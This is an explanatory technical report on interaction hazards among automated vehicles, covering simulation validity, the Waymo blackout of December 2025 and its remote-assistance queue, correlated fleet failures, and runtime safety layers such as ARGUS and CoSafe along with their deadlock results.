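This works only when the interactions that matter are between pairs. It can't represent a braking wave or a queue that blocks a third car's way out, since these depend on how many automated vehicles are close together. Aviation has the same gap on a smaller scale. EUROCONTROL ran no European simulations with more than two aircraft because it had too few recordings to build a reliable model, so it relied on American tests. It could justify this because aircraft receive simultaneous advice against two others in fewer than 1% of cases, whereas a city street nearly always has a third road user.

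To include such effects, engineers simulate a whole road, replace a growing share of the human driver models with automated ones, and count near misses. A common measure is the time to collision:

$$TTC = \frac{\text{distance between the vehicles}}{\text{speed at which they approach}}$$

A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, which researchers might count as a near miss. Two robotaxis standing nose to nose aren't closing at all, so they have no time to collision and are never counted. A study of different shares of automated vehicles in traffic should therefore also report blocked roads and waiting times.

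The results of such a simulation depend heavily on how the automated car is modelled. If the modeller assumes that it always reacts instantly and keeps a safe distance, that assumption will make the simulated traffic safer as the share of automated cars rises. In the on-ramp simulations of *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, the same share had opposite effects depending on how the automated cars drove, so the share alone is a poor predictor of the effect.

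### Are the simulated road users realistic?

Even in aviation, where good recordings exist, the choice of encounter model can change the estimated risk ratio more than a software upgrade does. Espindle and colleagues compared their risk ratios for TCAS 7.0 with earlier results from a European model.

| Situation | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews obey | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its advice | 9.85% | 23.1% |
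| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

Both columns use the same software. One reason for the difference is that 60% to 75% of the aircraft in the American encounters fly level, against 35% to 55% in the European ones, and climbing or descending aircraft are harder for TCAS to predict. Upgrading to version 7.1 lowered the American figure in the second row only slightly, from 9.85% to 9.61%.

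A model can pass broad checks of realism and still get a particular reaction wrong, as EUROCONTROL's newer model appears to have done. Engineers compared its statistics with the radar data and with an older model, experts judged whether its encounters looked operationally realistic, and two outside organisations ran samples on their own simulators. Yet in the model ACAS Xa reduced the number of vertical deviations of more than 300 feet by 24%, while in recorded encounters it increased them by 39%. EUROCONTROL advises trusting the recordings when the two disagree.

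Engineers can test simulated road users in a similar way. They give the simulator the first moments of a recorded street scene and let the simulated drivers continue. They repeat this many times and compare the resulting speeds, distances and collisions with those in the recording. Many runs are necessary because a driver who turned left could equally well have gone straight, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the simulator is wrong.

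A high score on this test would be weak evidence that a simulator represents automated vehicles accurately. If they make up 1% of the road users in the recordings, the simulator can misrepresent every one of them and still score almost as well. An agent trained to imitate people would also tend to resolve the narrow gap as people do, by creeping forward or giving up and reversing. A robotaxi tested against a thousand such agents might get through every time, and its developer would conclude that assumption A2 (the other road user goes first) is safe.

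Simulating varied human drivers can also misrepresent how robotaxis interact with each other. Simulated people differ, so when one hesitates, the next will probably go. Two robotaxis with the same software may hesitate for the same reason and for exactly the same time, and adding more human recordings to the training data won't reproduce that. Old recordings also don't show how people will drive once they have learned that robotaxis usually give way. Some may start to push in front of robotaxis, which would change interactions between human drivers and robotaxis as well.

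Recordings of automated vehicles would help, but they go out of date when a company updates its software. Testing against the other company's actual software would be better. EUROCONTROL could run the logic of both systems against each other because the aviation standards include it, as pseudocode for TCAS and as program code for ACAS X. Robotaxi companies are unlikely to publish theirs, but they could give each other a sealed copy that runs in a simulator without revealing how it works. They would have to agree on what sensor data the simulator provides and replace the copy with every release.

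## Fleets that share software and remote support

A robotaxi company can test its own cars against each other without a competitor's help. But its cars can also affect each other when they are miles apart, because they run the same software and rely on the same remote staff for help. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city.

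### The blackout of December 2025

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that isn't sure may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and wait for the answer. The assistant gives advice but doesn't drive. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages.

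Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The evening reports come from city records in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals go dark, and the cars cope for several hours |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
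| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the rest, 62 according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The 1,593 is the number of stops, about two per car, although KQED and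 the county transport authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. SFMTA considers 42 an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers, who knew which cars most urgently had to move, also had to wait in a queue. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

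Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their phone connection. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the number of requests. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars, and that he thought the company should have halted the service earlier.

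If Koopman is right, this was an interaction hazard, because a car that asked alone would soon have had its answer.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars about dark traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described better staffing for major incidents, but they gave no figures for the extra staff. They also declined to disclose how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

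The blackout does not appear to have led to any formal finding or penalty. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued in September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the blackout.

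California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further in April 2026 with the rules described in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now prepare a safety case that covers operations as well as hardware and software. They must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and report immobilised vehicles. The department can also restrict fleet size. The announcement mentions training and qualifications for remote assistants but no minimum number of assistants.

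In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, call for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. This makes sense because a larger fleet can overwhelm a support system that worked well for a small one.

### Errors that coincide

Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they get stuck independently, an average of 8 get stuck a day, and more than 20 get stuck on fewer than one day in 10,000. If they all get stuck for the same reason, none get stuck on 99 days out of 100 and all 800 get stuck on the remaining day. A safety case that adds up the expected number of stops for each car gives 8 a day in both cases, but a city can work around 8 stuck cars on different streets much more easily than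 800 at once.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. For $N$ cars that each get stuck with probability $p$, and a correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number stuck is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]}$$

With no correlation, $\sigma$ is about 2.8 cars here. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 25.

Correlation also makes test results less informative. For estimating an average failure rate, $n$ correlated trials are worth only

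$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the outcomes of 7,000 signal crossings had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 10. The true correlation could be much lower, but all of Waymo's crossings took place in one city on one day, and the cars shared a design. They say little about a blackout in heavy rain.

Other incidents in 2026 involved errors shared by many cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) mentions a glitch that sent Waymo cars into flooded streets in San Antonio, and trouble in construction zones that led the company to suspend its freeway service in May. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where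 it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

These were common-cause faults, not interaction hazards. But a company that finds such a fault in one city has good reason to restrict its cars everywhere, and passengers in other cities then lose the service at short notice.

A company could weaken the correlation by running different software in different cars. It would then have more combinations to test, and it would lose the main advantage of identical cars, which is that one update can correct them all.

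### A queue that grows by itself

Remote assistance connects cars that may have nothing else in common. A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars has 10 assistants, who need 30 seconds for each request. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every two hours, for a total of 400 requests an hour. That is enough work for about 3 assistants, so 10 seems more than enough.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help again after every 5 minutes of driving. The 10 assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to answer all 800 cars once. In that time, each car drives for 5 minutes and waits for about 35, so at any moment roughly 100 cars are moving and 700 are stopped.

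In general, if $N$ cars share $c$ assistants who take time $s$ per request, and each car drives for a time $T$ between requests, the wait including the answer is

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - T$$

as long as the assistants are busy all the time. In this example, they reach that point when each car asks once every 40 minutes, which is only three times the normal rate. To keep up with the blackout, the company would need about 73 assistants.

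Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February, for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). At the invented everyday rate, 3,000 cars would keep 12 or 13 assistants busy. At the invented blackout rate, the 829 cars in the affected area would need about 75, more than the worldwide total. The real rates may have been quite different, but a company with enough assistants for every normal day can still have far too few for a blackout in one city. Unless the company reserves some assistants for other places, a car that needs advice in Phoenix also has to wait.

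About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the March hearing, a San Francisco supervisor objected that people so far away had to assess an emergency in the city. Waymo's director of product management replied that location had made no difference and that the company could add assistants when demand rose. The formula supports his claim about location, provided the connection works. Whether adding assistants would be enough depends on how quickly they can start, since the backlog in December became serious within an hour.

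Having the cars ask fewer questions costs less than hiring more assistants. If each car in the hypothetical fleet asked only once every 40 minutes, 10 assistants could roughly keep up. Marking a blacked-out region on the map reduces the number of questions because one decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. But the cars then share that decision too, so if somebody marks the wrong area, every car there gets the same bad information.

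Remote assistants may also give worse advice when they are rushed. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that every company it questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

### Which car should move first?

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others. Smith doubts that a company can easily do this if its software and remote assistance treat each car as independent.

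In the invented queue, the order in which the assistant answers cars can change a delay from minutes to hours. Suppose ten of the cars stand nose to tail, only the front one has room to move, and an answer expires if the car can't act on it promptly. In the worst order, the front car gets its answer last in every 40-minute round. The other nine answers expire, so one car leaves per round and the line takes more than six hours to clear. An assistant who worked from the front would clear the line with ten answers, in five minutes.

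A first-come, first-served queue has no information about which car is in front, even though that car can hold up the others. Sam Gebler, who heads the San Francisco firefighters' union, says in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". Smith has seen requests sorted and assigned poorly elsewhere in the industry, and suspects that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

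### Other failures and the empty batteries

The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, before the blackout. While the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers called Waymo five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. SFMTA reports that the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

On 4 July 2026, crowds watched fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, then all tried to leave at once. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Many people there reported losing mobile phone service. Waymo said "several" vehicles were affected and blamed extreme congestion. It also told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. KQED reported that more than 30 of the cars spent hours blocking the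 only parking area for the show.

Some of the cars then ran out of power. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that Waymo's staff and the authorities needed several hours to get into the jam and remove the cars. A waiting robotaxi has to keep its computers and sensors running, so a long enough wait drains the battery. A remote assistant can't help a car with an empty battery, so a car that first needed a 30-second answer now needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

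Cars waiting for tow trucks form a second queue, which moves much more slowly. If ten crews each needed 45 minutes per car (again, invented numbers), fetching the 62 cars that crews retrieved after the blackout would take more than four and a half hours.

The two events probably had different main causes. In December, the connection seems to have worked well enough for requests to pile up, while in July some cars may have been unable to send any. Extra assistants would have helped only with the first problem. As Koopman pointed out after the fireworks, a car without communications can't get help, and if 100 cars get stuck together, a few dozen assistants can't free them all at once.

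### A safety case for the whole fleet

When a fleet shares software and remote support, one company is responsible for almost all of the resulting risk, because it chooses the software, employs or contracts the remote assistants, and decides how many cars to deploy. In a standoff between two companies' cars, no company is obviously responsible. UL 4600 already counts support processes as part of the item when safety depends on them, so a developer can include the fleet in its safety case without waiting for a new standard.

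The danger is that the safety case will assume that a remote assistant answers promptly, based on years of records from normal days. An analyst also cannot multiply the chance that a car needs help by the chance that no assistant is free, because a blackout causes both. A fleet-level case needs at least four claims in place of the assumption that assistants answer promptly.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
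| Assistants answer within a stated time even if every car in a city asks at once | Request logs from past outages, surge drills, and the largest fleet the staff can support |
| Cars wait where they do little harm | Records of where and how long cars stop, tests at busy intersections, battery use during long waits |
| Staff can clear a jam in a workable order | Simulated jams of the company's own cars, and exercises with tow crews and city dispatchers |
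| Cars remain acceptably safe without a connection | Tests that cut off a whole district, and measurements of backup networks in dense crowds |

For the claim about capacity, the company should also state when it will stop accepting passengers. A limit on waiting requests would be better than a limit on blocked streets, because the queue grows before the streets are blocked. Suspending the service is not enough to clear the streets, as the reports between 6 and 8 p.m. in December showed.

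A backup network may fail at the same time as the main one. Two phone companies may lose power in the same blackout, or become overloaded when a crowd leaves a fireworks show. The last resort therefore has to be something a car can do without remote help, such as pulling over before its connection fails completely.

San Francisco wants companies to test their emergency plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, where necessary, on the road. Such exercises would be useful evidence for all four claims, particularly if the city chose the scenario and didn't announce it in advance.

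### Is stopping the safe choice?

For a single car, there is a good argument for Waymo's design. A car that isn't sure about a dark intersection should stop, because a stationary car is unlikely to kill anyone, whereas one that drives out in front of a truck might. A 30-second wait does little harm, and even two minutes is usually tolerable.

The argument gets weaker as waits get longer and more cars stop, as in the earlier example of robotaxis caught in unexpected snow. The passengers may not be safe either. Barmann retells the account of a man who sat in an immobilised Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed its windscreen.

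It also matters where the car stops. Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3 on the industry's automation scale, which requires a person to be ready to take over. Robotaxis are supposed to be level 4, which means they can reach a safe state without that person.

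As a partial remedy, some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave the lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that by February 2026 they had done so only in training. At that speed a car covers 20 metres in about 22 seconds, which is enough to clear many intersections. The car would still have to wait for someone to send the command, so when many cars need help at once, it would be better for each car to leave the lane before asking.

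Waymo now wants its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively". That is probably the right direction, but it exchanges one risk for another, and the safety case has to cover the new one. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the figure doesn't separate crossings that an assistant had confirmed from those a car made alone. Even if every car had crossed alone, without a crash and independently of the others, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of about 1 in 2,300 crossings. At that rate, a fleet that crossed 7,000 dark signals in every blackout would average about three crashes each time.

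## Monitoring and intervening while vehicles are on the road

Waymo's new alert for surges in help requests gives its staff minutes to react. Two cars that meet at a junction can create a hazard within seconds, so any intervention there has to be automatic. One established method is runtime assurance, in which a separate layer of software checks what the driving software is about to do and overrides it if the result would be unsafe.

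### How a safety layer works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces run time assurance with the rescue of a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

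A runtime safety layer consists of a monitor, which predicts whether the vehicle is about to become unsafe, and a simpler backup controller, which takes over if it is. The main controller can be a person or a neural network. Engineers verify the small layer thoroughly and don't have to repeat that work after every update to the driving software, which makes the safety case easier to maintain. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the layer doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

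The monitor has to act while the backup can still help. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If a car can brake at $b$, it is safe at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall only if $d \geq v^2/2b$. Let $S$ be the set of all states (combinations of speed and distance) that meet this condition, and let $x(t)$ be the car's state at time $t$. The layer guarantees that

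$$x(0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \geq 0$$

This is a safety property, and a car can satisfy it by staying parked. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the same point about safety filters in general. They can guarantee safety but not liveness, because they leave progress to the main controller.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with small robots, every method it tested from one common family of safety filters led to deadlock when several robots had to avoid each other. The researchers added a rule that turned deadlocked robots away from each other. That works on an open floor, but two cars between rows of parked vehicles have no room to turn.

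A layer can also protect a whole group of vehicles. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that their layer prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even when the neural networks flying them sometimes give unsafe commands. But preventing collisions is again a safety property. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on driving focused on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not on whether the vehicle could still complete its trip.

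### ARGUS protects one car at a time

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety layer from Fudan University for a single automated vehicle. The layer predicts the next three seconds and checks whether the car will hit something, run a stop signal or stall. If several recent checks find a hazard, a cautious rule-based driver takes over and steers around obstacles where it can. It hands back control after a run of checks finds no hazard.

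In its own simulated tests, ARGUS roughly halved collisions and cut stalls by three quarters on one set of 220 routes. It took over before about 94% of violations, although about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also argue that the backup driver never stalls, given accurate perception. But ARGUS protected only one car in each test, so the tests did not cover encounters between two protected cars.

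### CoSafe protects everyone at the junction

The same group then built CoSafe, which moves the monitor from the car to a roadside unit with its own sensors. *CoSafe* describes a cycle that the system repeats several times a second:

1. Each automated vehicle sends the unit its position, speed, planned path and processed sensor data. The unit adds what its own sensors detect and predicts how all the traffic will move over the next three seconds.
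2. The unit checks for four hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, a deadlock, and a car that has stalled for no reason.
3. For each car with a hazard, it generates a set of possible paths. It discards those that leave the road or hit traffic it can't control, but always keeps the option of braking.
4. It searches for the best combination of paths, one per car, in which no two conflict. Staying close to the planned route counts in a path's favour, and braking is the last resort.
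5. The cars with hazards follow their assigned paths, and the others carry on with their own plans.

To find deadlocks, the unit builds a wait-for graph and checks it for cycles. Each road user is a point, and an arrow runs from each stationary road user to any other whose path conflicts with its own. If car A waits for car B and B waits for A, the arrows form a cycle. A car waiting for a pedestrian who is still walking is not part of a cycle, because the pedestrian isn't waiting for anyone.

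The published test has two weaknesses. It checks whether two cars' paths overlap, which is a symmetric relation, so two stationary cars with overlapping paths always have arrows running both ways between them. A car queued behind another could therefore appear deadlocked with it. The test also counts a car as stationary only if it stays below 0.1 m/s for a set time, so it would miss the Austin livelock.

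When two paths cross, the unit gives priority to the car that would reach the crossing first, and stores this decision so the cars don't keep swapping roles. Unequal priorities are a common way to break such ties. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) combines them with constraints that require progress towards intermediate goals. *LiveNet* (2024) cautions that priority rules often fail when other agents are unpredictable and may not cooperate, which can be true of human drivers.

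### Fewer collisions, more deadlocks

The researchers tested CoSafe on InterDrive, a set of 46 simulated routes through intersections, merges and lane changes. Each route had 2 to 8 automated vehicles on overlapping paths, along with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They used seven driving systems, and in the main test all the automated vehicles on a route ran the same one. They could compare CoSafe with ARGUS on three of the systems (TCP, UniAD and VAD), which turn sensor data directly into a planned path.

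| | Collisions: no layer | ARGUS | CoSafe | Deadlocks: no layer | ARGUS | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

With ARGUS, total collisions fell from 296 to 61 and deadlocks rose from 14 to 40. The rise in deadlocks from 4 to 6 for TCP could be chance, but the rise from 1 to 16 for VAD is hard to attribute to chance. Part of the increase may come from cars that would otherwise have crashed before they could get stuck. *CoSafe* attributes the increase to cars that give way independently, with no shared decision about who goes first.

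In most places, 26 deadlocks are better than 235 collisions, so these results are no reason to remove such layers. But they show that good performance on one car isn't enough for a safety case to treat a layer as harmless to traffic. A developer who had tested ARGUS on a single car would have expected fewer cars to get stuck, but more did.

Across all seven systems, CoSafe cut collisions from 371 to 30 and deadlocks from 56 to 18. Autoware, the most cautious of the seven, had only 2 collisions without a layer but 21 deadlocks, and its cars covered less than half of their routes on average. Judged by collisions alone, it would have looked like the best system in the test. (Its published success rates fit 32 routes, not 46, so its counts aren't directly comparable with the others.)

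### Why the cars have to choose together

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of CoSafe, using TCP as the driving system.

| Version | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 21 | 4 |
| Each car takes its own best path | 82 | 1 |
| Conflicting cars brake at random for a short time | 26 | 8 |
| Cars choose in order of expected arrival | 18 | 2 |
| Joint search without the deadlock and stall checks | 2 | 9 |
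| Joint search with roadside sensors only | 14 | 5 |
| Complete CoSafe | 2 | 1 |

When each car took its own best path, there were nearly four times as many collisions as with no protection, because the cars' plans conflicted. There was only one deadlock, because the cars kept moving and often collided.

Without the deadlock and stall checks, the joint search prevented collisions just as well, but there were more than twice as many deadlocks as with no layer at all. The layer therefore needs an explicit requirement to keep traffic moving, as well as a shared view of the junction. A simple order-of-arrival rule kept deadlocks almost as low as the complete system did, so the joint search seems to matter mainly for preventing collisions.

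The researchers then mixed TCP, UniAD and a third system, LMDrive, on the same routes, as if the cars came from different makers. CoSafe cut collisions from 51 to 9 and deadlocks from 6 to 2. This is encouraging because the unit had no information about which system each car ran. But all the cars used one shared model to process their sensor data for the unit, and competing makers would first have to agree on a common format.

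CoSafe was less effective over poor radio connections but still useful. With TCP, a delay of half a second led to 6 collisions and 3 deadlocks, and losing 30% of messages led to 3 collisions and 2 deadlocks. At 10 m/s, a car travels 5 metres in half a second, so the unit's instructions were noticeably out of date. But the researchers delayed or dropped only the messages from the unit to the cars. The version that uses only roadside sensors gives some idea of what happens when the cars' own messages never arrive.

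### The layer needs its own safety case

All of these results come from simulations in which the driving systems crashed far more often than commercial robotaxis do. That makes CoSafe's false alarms look less important than they would be on a real street. On average, about one in six of its interventions was unnecessary. If hazards were 1,000 times rarer on real streets than in the simulations and false alarms were just as frequent, only about 1 in 200 interventions would be necessary.

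Each unnecessary intervention can cause harm, for example if a car brakes suddenly in front of a close follower. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor on both how much it adds to safety and how much it reduces availability. For a layer that controls several vehicles, the score should also include the effects on everyone else. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots would have switched off a system that often intervened without reason, and lost its protection.

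CoSafe also leaves some deadlocks unresolved. It plans only forward paths, although reversing may be the only way out of a deadlock at a narrow gap. If the cars are already too close for any forward path to work, it stops them all. With VAD, deadlocks rose from 1 to 5 under CoSafe, probably because this fallback turned some imminent collisions into deadlocks.

A roadside unit also introduces failures that no single car has:

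- An error in its map or its predictions can misdirect several cars at once.
- A blackout can disable it together with the traffic signals, just when the cars most need coordination.
- A forged message could steer a car.
- A car's own emergency braking may conflict with the assigned path.

The last of these resembles the conflicting instructions at Überlingen, and every maker would need the same rule about which command takes priority. The unit should also stop giving instructions when its sensors fail, so each car's safety case must hold without it. The F-16 system has a similar requirement that it must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

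Somebody would have to own the safety case for the unit. A city could, which would give the junction the kind of joint owner a quarry has, but the companies would have to reveal their cars' planned paths and let the city override them. An existing classification of cooperative driving includes "prescriptive cooperation", in which an authorised body directs particular vehicles. It doesn't specify who should pay when a car follows that body's instructions and hits a cyclist. The unit also can't direct the cyclist or any human driver.

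### Safety cases tied to live data

A monitor can also show that the safety case has become false. A dynamic safety case links its claims to data from operation, so the argument changes with the data. *CUBICS* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the argument valid throughout the system's life by monitoring it, finding gaps and updating the case. UL 4600's indicators already attach measurements to claims, and a dynamic case adds a rule for how each measurement changes confidence in the argument.

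In *ACCESS* (2024), Wei, Foster and colleagues argue that safety cases for autonomous systems must evolve during operation with as little human intervention as possible. Engineers still mostly trace by hand which claims a change affects. The researchers' prototype links claims to the designs, analyses and proofs behind them, so that a computer can find the affected claims. They demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

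Many monitors report only whether the system has violated a limit, which makes it hard to say how much weaker the overall argument has become. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, put numbers on this. After $r$ observations that support a claim and $s$ that contradict it, belief, disbelief and uncertainty are

$$B = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad D = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad U = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

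In one example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. More uncertainty is then added by hand because the test data may be unrepresentative. During operation, the method counts successes and violations in separate time windows. Windows without violations gradually raise confidence, while a violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief.

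This immediate penalty suits interaction hazards. Suppose a robotaxi has got through 998 of 1,000 narrow gaps in time. A competitor then updates its software, and 10 of the next 100 encounters end in a standoff. The failure rate is 10% in the latest window but only 1.1% over all 1,100 encounters, because most of those took place in different traffic, before the update.

The method assumes that the windows are independent, which is doubtful if one blocked street causes trouble for hours. In the cone example, the simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, but a car on the road has no record of the cones it missed. Standoffs are easier to measure because the car's log shows that it didn't get through.

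### Indicators for interaction

Companies can work out what to monitor from the safety case itself, an approach that *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) discusses. For interaction hazards, useful ones might include:

| Claim | Indicator | Reason to revise the case |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicles clear narrow gaps | Confirmed deadlocks per 1,000 meetings with automated vehicles | The rate exceeds the one in the case |
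| The car keeps making progress | Time spent without getting closer to the destination, moving or not | Long delays become more common, which may mean livelock |
| The safety layer doesn't block traffic | Share of overrides that end in a long standstill | The share rises after any company's update |
| The car doesn't amplify slowdowns | Its drop in speed divided by that of the car ahead | The ratio is regularly above 1 |
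| The evidence fits current traffic | Share of meetings with each other company's vehicles | A share doubles |

The last indicator can give a warning before any standoff happens. A company can measure it with its cars' cameras, without knowing which software the other vehicles run.

The first requires a way to recognise deadlocks from outside. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a wait-for graph from the cars' movements alone and used it to search for deadlocks in simulation. Human reviewers of the recordings confirmed 68% of the detected deadlocks for one driving system and 40% for another, compared with 46% and 20% for a simple timer for stuck cars.

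With that many false alarms, a person should check a detected deadlock before it permanently changes the safety case. False alarms can also distort comparisons between systems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the first system cooperates better because their detector flagged about 65 deadlocks for it and 123 for the other, but reviewers confirmed nearly equal numbers, about 46 and 48. The reviewers checked only the flagged cases, so nobody knows how many deadlocks the detector missed.

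A company that monitors only its own cars has to guess what another company's car was waiting for. A roadside unit like CoSafe's would receive both cars' plans, so its operator could tell both companies that their cars were waiting for each other. The companies would find this much easier to accept than letting the operator override their cars.
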